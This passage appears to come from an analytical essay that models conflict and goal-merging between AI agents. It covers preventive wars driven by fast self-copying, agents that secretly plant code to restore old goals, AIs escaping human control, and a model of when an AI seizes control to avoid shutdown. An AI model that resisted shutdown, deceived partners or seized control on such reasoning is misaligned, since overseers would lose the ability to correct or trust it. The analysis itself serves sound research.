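Within two months of the first post, Dai described a related problem in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008). One AI wants at least 60% of the universe made into paperclips, and the other wants at least 60% made into staples. Each considers anything less worthless. A merged successor that weighted the two goals equally would pursue whichever was slightly more likely to succeed, so the AI with the other goal would refuse to merge. Both could accept a roughly even chance for each goal, but no weighted sum of their utilities ranks such a gamble above both of its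 possible results.

The AIs could avoid this problem by handing their assets to the successor first and then tossing a coin to decide its goal. Powell's objection to coin tosses, that the loser may fight, no longer applies if the loser has nothing left to fight with. They could also weight the toss by strength, for example with a 60% chance of paperclips and a 40% chance of thumbtacks. Small changes in strength would then produce small changes in what each side could expect, as they do in the ratio form.

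### When the agents disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone agrees on how likely each outcome is. In Dai's second example, two AIs find a locked safe, and each is 90% sure of a different combination. Each values the contents at 3 and must give up 2 for each attempt, so it would try its own combination, for an expected return of 2.7. A successor that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45% chance. Its expected return from an attempt would be only 1.35, less than the 2 it would give up, so it would leave the safe alone. Two AIs that foresaw this would not merge.

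*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) works out what such a successor should do instead. In its example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, while Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot gives the whole cake to whoever was right about the colour, each expects a value of 27, compared with 20 from an even split.

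No robot with fixed weights can do this. If Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, the robot always splits the cake. Outside that range, it gives the whole cake to the same person whatever the cake's colour. Critch and Russell prove that the robot should use each owner's own beliefs to judge what is good for that owner, and multiply each owner's weight by the probability that owner had given to what the robot observes. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, the weights become nine to one in Alice's favour.

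The same method could prevent wars between overconfident rivals. In Fearon's $100 dispute, no fixed split satisfies two parties who are each certain of winning. But each would expect to receive the full $100 from a successor that gave all the money to whichever side won a trusted simulation. The loser would want to back out after seeing the result, so the successor would need control of the money before running the simulation.

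Critch and Russell assume that each side knows what the other believes and still disagrees. Real negotiators might change their minds when they learn that a well-informed rival expects to win. The method is for disagreements that remain after each side has taken the other's beliefs into account.

In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, an earlier version of the work, Critch (2017) explains why the details of a merger matter to nations. If nations find it too hard to agree on what a shared AI system should do, they will probably build separate ones and might race to make them more powerful.

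### Arming for the weights

Even a perfectly designed merger need not reduce arming. The following arithmetic applies the fixed-prize contest to a merger and doesn't come from a published paper. Two rivals contest a prize of 100 in every period, with m = 1, and each values a period's goods at 0.9 times those of the period before. Without a merger, each arms with 25 per period, which is worth

25 / (1 − 0.9) = 250

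in total. Now suppose that they arm once and then merge for good, and that each side's share of every future prize equals its share of the arms. They are now competing for the whole series of prizes, which is worth 100/(1 − 0.9) = 1,000. Each therefore arms with a quarter of that, or 250. The merger has moved ten periods' worth of arming to the beginning without reducing it, and each side still ends with 250.

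In the example, the sides would arm less if they didn't have 250 to spend at the start, or if their shares depended less on arms. The table compares rivals that settle every period with rivals that merge once.

| | Arming by each side, settling every period | Arming by each side, merging once | Each side ends with, merging once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares follow arms | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Shares follow arms, but neither side can spend more than 100 in a period | 250 | 100 | 400 |
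| Half of a prize would survive a war, and the sides split the gain from peace equally | 125 | 125 | 375 |

In the last row, the lower arming comes entirely from the division rule, which would help just as much without a merger.

The limit on resources matters a great deal in the baseline model, where arms use up output. Suppose each side has 100 units of resources in every period, and they merge at the end of the first. Both put all their resources into arms in the first period. The successor then produces 200 goods in every later period, and each side's half is worth 900 in total. If they had never merged, each would have put 50 into arms every period and ended with 500. But most of this gain depends on merging quickly. If the merger took five periods to arrange, and weapons lasted that long, both sides would produce only weapons until then and end with about 590 each.

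The period before a merger could also be dangerous. In Fearon's example, two sides are contesting $100 and a war would cost each of them $20, so a peaceful split is possible unless striking first raises a side's chance of winning by more than 20 percentage points. If a war would settle the whole series of prizes, worth 1,000, and still cost each side 20, an advantage of just over 2 points would rule out every peaceful split. So although a merger would prevent all later wars between the two agents, it would make a first strike more tempting beforehand.

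Two agents could foresee all this and merge as soon as they met, giving each agent's goals the weight that an arms race would have produced. That would avoid the arms race if they could merge faster than they could arm and neither had expected the meeting. An agent that expected to meet a rival would arm in advance, because its strength when they met would help determine the weight its goals received. The agents could agree to ignore weapons and base the weights on resources, but each would then gain by seizing unclaimed resources before the other did.

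### Trusting the successor

Dai thought that checking a new AI during its construction would be much easier than proving what code an existing AI was running. This is plausible, since both sides can watch every step and neither needs to reveal its own code. But the approach assumes that the two sides can write a goal into an AI and confirm that it is there, which nobody can do reliably with today's neural networks.

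Each side also has to hand over everything it owns. If one secretly kept a copy of itself and a few data centres, the successor would have a rival from the start. The other side would be worse off than after a broken arms treaty, because it would no longer exist to respond.

Agents that can rewrite themselves could all adopt the same combined goal without needing a new AI, as long as someone could confirm that each had really changed. Dai suggested a trusted third party for this, but noted that the process might stop when only two blocs remained, since there would be no third party left.

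*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) discusses how an agent could cheat. The agent would usually serve its old goal best if others only believed that it had changed. It might therefore adopt the new goal sincerely but hide a program in itself that would later restore the old one. The changed agent might not know about the program and would no longer want to change back, so it would have to spend resources searching itself for sabotage by its former self. Its partners would trust it less in the meantime. That spending is a kind of arming, since it protects what the agent now values from seizure.

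Some agents may be unable to merge. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* points out that an AI beyond human control probably couldn't merge with one that people can shut down or change, because its goals would then depend on what those people decided. AIs that remained under human control could therefore face a bloc of AIs that didn't, and they couldn't join it unless they escaped that control too.

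### More than two rivals

Mergers should save the most when there are many rivals. In the fixed-prize contest with m = 1, N equal rivals each arm with P(N − 1)/N², so in total they spend

P(N − 1)/N.

When N rivals compete for a prize P, each expects to end with P/N². With a prize of 100, ten rivals spend 90 in total and each expects to end with 1, while two rivals spend 50 in total and each expects to end with 25. If all ten merged their goals with equal weights and without arming first, each would get 10.

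Getting there in small steps is harder. Four separate rivals each expect 6.25, so any two of them expect 12.5 together. If those two merge, three contestants remain and each expects 11.1. The pair loses 1.4 while each outsider gains about 4.9, so every rival would prefer that others merge. A merger of three out of four leaves the three better off, because together they get 25 instead of 18.75, but with ten rivals at least eight have to merge at once to benefit.

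*Merger in Contests* (Huck, Konrad and Müller, 2000) finds that whether a merger leaves the merging contestants better off depends on the number of contestants, how decisive the contest is and what form it takes afterwards. Two contestants may also do better by sharing a goal but keeping separate forces, an option examined in *Merger and Collusion in Contests* (Huck, Konrad and Müller, 2002). The table uses the ratio form to calculate the total that two of four rivals can expect to end with.

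| m | Stay rivals | Merge into one contestant | Share a goal, with two forces if that helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31.3 | 22.2 | 31.5 |
| 1 | 12.5 | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| 1.3 | 1.3 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

When m is below 1, two small forces are more effective than one large force of the same total size, so two AIs that merged their goals would probably keep their forces separate. When m is above about 1.1, even two of four rivals gain by merging, because four separate rivals use up nearly the whole prize fighting over it. More decisive weapons therefore increase arming but also give small groups a reason to merge.

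An agent may gain by staying out even when a large merger is about to happen. If nine of ten rivals merge, the tenth faces a single opponent and expects 25, compared with the 10 it would get by joining. It might do even better by merging with the bloc later. If it could acquire as many arms as the bloc, it would bargain as an equal and might receive half the prize. With five or more rivals, each would rather stay out while the others merge, so the merger might never begin.

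The agents could avoid this by agreeing that nobody merges unless everyone does. *Endogenous formation of alliances in conflicts* (Bloch, 2010) surveys models of this kind and finds that peace among all the rivals is always stable if one departure would break up the whole group, but less secure if the others would stay together. Once nine AI agents have merged, however, they can't easily threaten to become nine rivals again. The agents would have to make the condition binding before anyone merged and know about every possible member. An agent built a year later could still hold out.

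Merging goals has an advantage over an ordinary alliance, whose members may fight over the prize after winning it. Suppose three rivals compete for a prize of 100, with m = 1. If they compete separately, each expects to gain 11.1 after paying for arms. Now suppose two of them ally, but each pays for its own arms and they must compete with each other if they win. Victory is then worth only 25 to each ally, and each also leaves part of the arming to the other. The alliance spends 4, its enemy spends 16, and each ally expects to gain 3. If the two merge their goals instead, they spend 25 as one contestant, and each expects to gain 12.5.

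Merging also removes the risk that one ally will desert another. An early study that Bloch cites found that only 27% of allies honoured their commitments when war came, though later work that accounted for the exact terms of the treaties put the figure at about 75%.

Merged blocs still arm against outsiders. Merging reduces total arming most when every agent was competing for itself, and can increase it when agents already belonged to groups that shared their winnings but not the burden of arming. Twenty separate rivals would devote 95 in total to arming, and merging them into two blocs would cut that to 50. But if the twenty already belonged to two loose groups of ten, free-riding would have held the total to 5, and merging each group's goals would end the free-riding and raise the total to 50.

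### Changing one's own goals

Agents can also merge their goals only in part. Miller and colleagues expect some agents to adopt part of each other's goals to form lasting coalitions. In the baseline model, this has the same effect as goodwill. If each side gives a tenth of its weight to the other's goods, arming falls from 50 to 44, and if each gives a quarter, it falls to 33. A partial exchange brings only part of the benefit, but both agents still exist if something goes wrong.

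An agent can also change its goals without its rival's agreement, to gain an advantage. Miller and colleagues explain that it will do so when the change serves its old goals, which usually requires other agents to see the change and treat the agent better because of it. For example, it might make itself hate receiving less than $80 out of $100, which would work like a binding demand for $80. In another of their examples, an agent that wants paperclips makes itself hate green ones. Its future enemies will then make green paperclips to hurt it, which serves its original goal.

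Such changes can raise arming. Kräkel and Sliwka (2002) study company owners who compete in a contest and can reward their managers for sales as well as profit. Each owner gains by making their manager more aggressive, but when all the owners do this, they all end up worse off. AI agents could do the same by making themselves want the prize more than their old goals justify. With two equal rivals and m = 1, neither gains from this. With three rivals and a prize of 100, each gains by raising the value it places on the prize until all three value it at 120. Each then arms with 27 instead of 22 and, judged by its old goal, ends with 7 instead of 11.

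Merging can also leave an agent with a goal opposed to its original one. Suppose a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser each adopt an equal mix of the two goals. They then meet a stronger agent that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goals. Their mixed goal may favour giving in, because cooperation among the three would produce many more thumbtacks. The former paperclip maximiser would then hate paperclips, having agreed to both changes.

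Miller and colleagues suggest that an agent changing its goals could protect itself by including in the first change a rule against any later change that would be bad for its original goal. But a partner will trust the agent less if its new goals are easier to abandon later. A partner that wanted to maximise thumbtacks, for example, would want the rule to protect thumbtacks too.

Competition among many agents could change their goals far more. Miller and colleagues describe an environment where numerous AIs have the same technology, don't limit competition among themselves, and die if they fall slightly behind. Each can attract allies and deter enemies by giving more weight to keeping promises or taking revenge and less to its original goals. An AI that didn't make this change would lose resources to those that did, so the survivors might keep almost nothing of their original goals.

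The AIs could agree that each one's original goal must keep at least, say, half of the total weight among its goals. An AI might still cheat by making a further change that only one neighbour could see. Miller and colleagues stress that convergence on nearly identical goals is only a possibility, and even identical goals wouldn't guarantee peace. If every surviving AI mainly wanted its own survival, they would all compete for the same resources.

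## What changes when agents can multiply quickly?

A country that wants more soldiers has to recruit them from a population that grows slowly. An AI agent with spare computing power can start more copies of itself within minutes. In the baseline model, however, fast growth doesn't by itself make rivals devote more of their resources to arms. With m = 1, two equal rivals put half of their resources into arms whether each has 100 units or 1,000. (Under the difference form of the contest function, growth does raise the share.)

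Uneven growth can lower the share of resources spent on arms. At m = 1, both sides hold equal arms until one has three times the other's resources. Beyond that, according to Garfinkel and Skaperdas, the poorer side puts everything into arms. The table applies the baseline model to two rivals, one of which stays at 100 units of resources while the other grows.

| Richer side's resources | Richer side arms with | Poorer side arms with | Share of all resources in arms | Richer side's chance of winning |
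|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 50% | 50% |
| 400 | 124 | 100 | 45% | 55% |
| 10,000 | 905 | 100 | 10% | 90% |

The poorer side gains from its rival's growth. It expects to get 50 goods when the two are equal and 124 when its rival has 400 units, because the rival's extra output adds to the goods that both are contesting. But this calculation covers only one period. Over several periods, the side that is falling behind may prefer to fight before the gap widens.

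### Fighting before the balance shifts

Suppose that 100 goods are at stake now and another 100 later. A war now would settle who gets both, and 90% of the goods would survive it. Side A would win such a war 80% of the time. Side B is copying itself quickly, so A would win only 10% of the time if it waited for the second period. War now is therefore worth

0.8 × 0.9 × 200 = 144

to A. If A keeps the peace, the most that B can give it in the first period is all 100 goods. In the second period, A could expect only 9 goods from a war, and it gets 14 if the two sides split the gain from avoiding one equally. Peace is then worth at most 114 to A, so A attacks.

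B expects only 36 goods from this war. Both sides would do better if A took all the goods in the first period and 54 in the second, for a total of 154 to A and 46 to B. B would promise this, and a binding promise would prevent the war, but without one A knows that B could insist on 86 goods by the second period.

A smaller shift would also make peace possible. If A expected to win 60% of the time in the second period, peace could be worth up to 159 to it. With these numbers, A attacks only if it expects its later chance of winning to be below about 43%. A slower shift also helps, because it gives B more time to compensate A before B becomes much stronger.

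Powell finds that large, rapid shifts in power are the common mechanism behind preventive wars, attacks that exploit a first-strike advantage, and fights over things that affect future strength. Monteiro and Debs note in *An Economic Theory of War* (2018) that economic shifts this large and fast are very rare among states. Such shifts might be more common among agents that can copy themselves.

Payne's simulated nuclear crises provide some indirect evidence on how AI models behave when time is running out. On a scale where 125 means nuclear threats and 1,000 means all-out nuclear war, GPT-5.2's median peak escalation was 175 in games with no deadline and 900 in games with one. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

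### How fast the balance could shift

The number of copies an agent can run depends on its computing power and how much each copy needs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the price of running a model with a given score on a difficult science test by a factor of 3.2 per year, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 6.8. At that rate, an agent with algorithms three months ahead of its rival's could run about a third more copies on the same chips. A one-year lead would give it about three times as many, which is roughly the ratio at which the poorer side in the baseline model puts everything into arms.

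Training is also becoming more efficient. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. It estimates that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level falls about sixfold per year, with estimates ranging from no improvement to a factor of 50. Two rivals could look at the same evidence and disagree about whether one of them was about to pull far ahead.

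Fast progress doesn't shift the balance between two rivals if both make it. Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models in late 2025 were within about 0.2 points of each other on a scale where the best score was rising by 0.55 points a year, so the leading developers were probably only a few months apart. The balance would shift much only if one developer sped up while the others didn't, perhaps by using its own AI systems to do research.

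Rivals might see such a change when there wasn't one. In tests on simulated data, the researchers' method usually detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months. But it also raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average when the rate hadn't changed. The researchers recommend using it only to flag cases for further investigation. A rival that feared a preventive attack if it waited might not have time to investigate.

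### War to remove a rival

Equal rivals may fight even if they expect to stay equal. The winner of a war may never have to arm against the loser again, whereas rivals that settle have to keep arming. Garfinkel and Skaperdas model this with a fixed prize in each of two periods. They assume that a war eliminates the loser for good and destroys the same fraction of the goods in both periods. If the rivals settle, they split the gain from avoiding war equally. Once they have armed for the first period, they prefer war if

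s > (1 + λ) / (1 + λ + λm/2),

where λ is the weight they give to the second period. With λ = m = 1, the threshold is 0.8.

Suppose that each prize is 100 and s is 0.9. Once the rivals have bought their first-period arms, a war is worth 90 to each. Settling is worth 50 now and 27.5 later, because each would have to buy another 22.5 units of arms in the second period. That total of 77.5 is less than 90, so they fight to avoid arming again.

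Neither side gains from this overall. Each expects a war over both prizes, so it buys 45 units of arms in the first period and ends with 45. If they had settled in both periods, each would have bought 22.5 units of arms twice and ended with 55. Total arming is the same, but the war destroys 20 goods. A binding agreement not to rearm in the second period would make settling worth 100 when the sides choose between settling and war, more than the 90 from war.

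Patience makes war more attractive because the winner saves on arms later. If λ is only 0.5, the threshold is 0.86. Garfinkel and Skaperdas add that a longer horizon would have a similar effect to greater patience. If the contest continued indefinitely and each period counted 0.9 times as much as the one before, the threshold would be about 0.69. With m = 1, the threshold can't fall below two thirds, however patient the rivals are. An AI agent that could run indefinitely might be more patient than a human ruler, but an agent built for short tasks might give later periods no weight.

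AI agents might also fight less destructive wars. If one took over its rival's data centres by stealing passwords, the computers could survive intact and s could be close to 1. Even a destructive war might do little lasting harm if the winner could rebuild quickly. If the second period's goods escaped damage, the threshold would fall from 0.8 to about 0.67. But a losing agent could wipe its data or wreck its chips. A rival that expected this might not go to war, because it would gain so little.

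Permanently removing an AI agent could be harder than capturing its computers, because a single hidden copy might start again elsewhere. Suppose a loser that survives regains equal strength by the second period. With s = 0.9 and λ = m = 1, war is then worthwhile only if it eliminates the loser more than 38% of the time. With s = 0.85, the threshold is 65%. Easy copying can therefore make this kind of war less attractive, at least if the loser's backups have computers to run on.

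### Power shifts between people and AI systems

People could be the side falling behind. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein considers AI systems that have goals in conflict with people's, can reason strategically and are about as powerful as humanity. He argues that wars between them and people would be especially likely, partly because the AI systems' power could grow so fast. More computing power and data tend to improve AI systems predictably, but some abilities may appear suddenly, and systems that improve themselves could speed up progress.

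Goldstein worries most about sudden jumps in power. Rivals may be able to adjust a bargain repeatedly during a gradual shift, but a sudden one gives the declining side less time to build up its own strength, find allies or reach an agreement. The rising side may also strike first because it expects a preventive attack. The evidence for sudden jumps in overall power is weaker than the evidence for fast growth. Goldstein relies on research in which models abruptly improved on particular tests. Progress was much steadier on Ho and colleagues' combined scale, although its rate roughly doubled in 2024.

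Some agreements between people and AI systems would shift power between them. If people let AI systems improve themselves a little, the systems could more easily demand more. Accepting an off-switch would make it harder for the systems to resist later demands. Goldstein compares this to a dispute over the Golan Heights, where whoever holds the high ground gains a military advantage.

He proposes limiting how fast AI capabilities can grow and preventing AI systems from improving other AI systems. A limit that both sides could verify would reduce the danger of a preventive war, but not necessarily the share of resources that equal rivals spend on arms.

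States may be slow to react to a rival's AI progress. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that they are unlikely to start a preventive war over superintelligence, because policymakers without concrete evidence would probably dismiss it as science fiction. But they might risk nuclear war if they could see a rival's leading AI systems improving themselves at an explosive rate. Better monitoring could therefore make a preventive attack more likely, by convincing a state that it was about to lose its position.

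### When would an AI system seize control?

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an AI system that receives one unit of reward in each period until people shut it down. The system can instead seize control, which brings a one-time loss of reward but removes the risk of shutdown. If the chance of shutdown is 1% per period and the system values each period's reward at 0.99 times that of the period before, cooperation is worth about 50 units and a takeover is worth 99 minus the one-time loss. The system therefore seizes control if that loss is less than about 49 units. A less patient system, with a factor of 0.9 and a 10% chance of shutdown, would accept a loss of only 3.7 units.

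Saklakov concludes that stable peace is impossible if the system would lose nothing by seizing control, because people who understood its incentives would shut it down first. That conclusion depends on the strong assumptions that a takeover always succeeds, the chance of shutdown is fixed, and the two sides can't bargain. If the patient system would lose 1 unit by seizing control and would be shut down after a failed attempt, it needs at least a 52% chance of success before a takeover is worthwhile.

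Bargaining could also change the result. A choice between full trust and immediate shutdown leaves out the agreements that usually prevent wars. If people could bind themselves to reduce the chance of shutdown to 0.1% per period, the patient system would accept a loss of only 8 units to seize control, instead of 49. But people might refuse, to keep the power to correct a dangerous system.

The model also leaves out growth in the system's power, which Saklakov acknowledges would complicate the analysis. Suppose a takeover has no cost and would succeed 60% of the time if attempted now, but would be certain to succeed if attempted ten periods from now. Attempting it now is worth about 59 units to the patient system, while waiting is worth about 90, even with the risk of shutdown before then. A system whose power is growing may therefore cooperate for the time being. As in the example of sides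 A and B, people have a reason to fight early because they are the side whose relative power is shrinking.

### Rivals that nobody has counted

An agent that can copy itself may have hidden copies, and other agents may be hiding too. In *First Attack, Final Offensive*, Dam (2026) considers an agent that has found another and must decide whether to attack it, collaborate with it or do neither. The agent wants to survive as long as possible and can never be sure it knows of every other agent nearby. The others may help the agent, attack it or attack the one it has found, and their response may depend on what the agent does.

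In one example, an agent has found another that will attack it in every later period, with a 99% chance of destroying it each time. Without attacks, the agent has a 90% chance of surviving each period. A first strike has a 90% chance of preventing further attacks. If no one else acts, striking gives the agent an average of 2.63 periods out of three, compared with 1.91 if it does nothing.

Dam shows that if the agent thinks there is at most a 44.5% chance that some unseen agent will act, striking is still the better choice, whatever else it believes. Above that level, striking may still be best, but the agent would need to know something about how the unseen agents would respond. For example, an unseen ally might help the agent only if the agent didn't attack. The threshold falls to 39.8% when the agent looks six periods ahead instead of two, and to 3.9% when it looks two hundred periods ahead.

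An attack can also have good consequences, so the result doesn't show that restraint is safer. In another of Dam's examples, a strike reveals the attacker to a weak enemy, which attacks it. A stronger enemy that had intended to target the original attacker then goes after someone else, because the original attacker may already be gone. Dam therefore recommends neither attack nor restraint.

The case for a first strike is more robust when unseen agents respond slowly. Over six periods, the threshold rises from 39.8% to 76.8% if these agents need five periods to respond instead of one. Dam's model is best known for its application to civilisations separated by interstellar distances, but AI agents on the same network could respond almost at once. An agent with many hidden rivals nearby would therefore find it hard to justify a first strike by studying only the rival it could see.

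### Turning workers into soldiers

A copy that repairs software today might be able to attack other systems tomorrow. This could let agents hold fewer arms in peacetime, because they could turn workers into soldiers when needed. The following calculations extend the baseline model with m = 1 and R = 100 and don't come from a published paper.

Suppose both sides can convert workers to arms instantly and can always see when the other does so. If one starts to arm, the other matches it. Both end up with 50 units of arms, and each expects at most 50 goods, compared with 100 at peace. Neither gains by starting to arm, so neither needs to hold any arms in advance. A small force also gives its owner no bargaining advantage, because its rival can match it before the talks end.

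This works only if each side gets enough warning. Suppose one side secretly arms with a token force while the other is unarmed. If the victim notices too late, the attacker gets nearly all the goods that survive, or about 180 when s = 0.9. If the victim notices in time, both sides arm with 50 and fight on equal terms, and the attacker expects 45. Peace is worth 100, so a surprise attack is worthwhile if the chance that the victim notices in time is below about 59%.

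Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) explain that a side that holds back from a first strike lets the advantage pass to its opponent, much as a declining side does by waiting. The faster agents can convert workers into arms, the less warning they may have of an attack. An army has to move troops and vehicles, but an agent's copies in a data centre can switch tasks without any visible change outside. In Payne's simulations, Gemini 3 Flash made the only deliberate choice of all-out nuclear war, by the fourth turn of a scenario about fear of a first strike.

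Agents that expected no warning of an attack could keep enough arms ready to make a surprise attack unprofitable. To deter a rival that can secretly convert any number of workers, each side needs about 25 units of arms when s is 0.9 and about 7 when s is 0.7. Both amounts are less than the 50 units in the baseline model, provided that the two sides have agreed to divide the goods equally regardless of their arms. Fast conversion could therefore reduce peacetime arming even between rivals that can't detect an attack in advance.

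Spreading copies across many sites would also help, because an attacker would be less likely to disable them all before any could arm. The victim would need spare chips at those sites, and keeping chips idle for this purpose is itself a form of arming. Hidden sites would give the most protection, but they would also make it harder for a rival to check that the agent wasn't preparing an attack.
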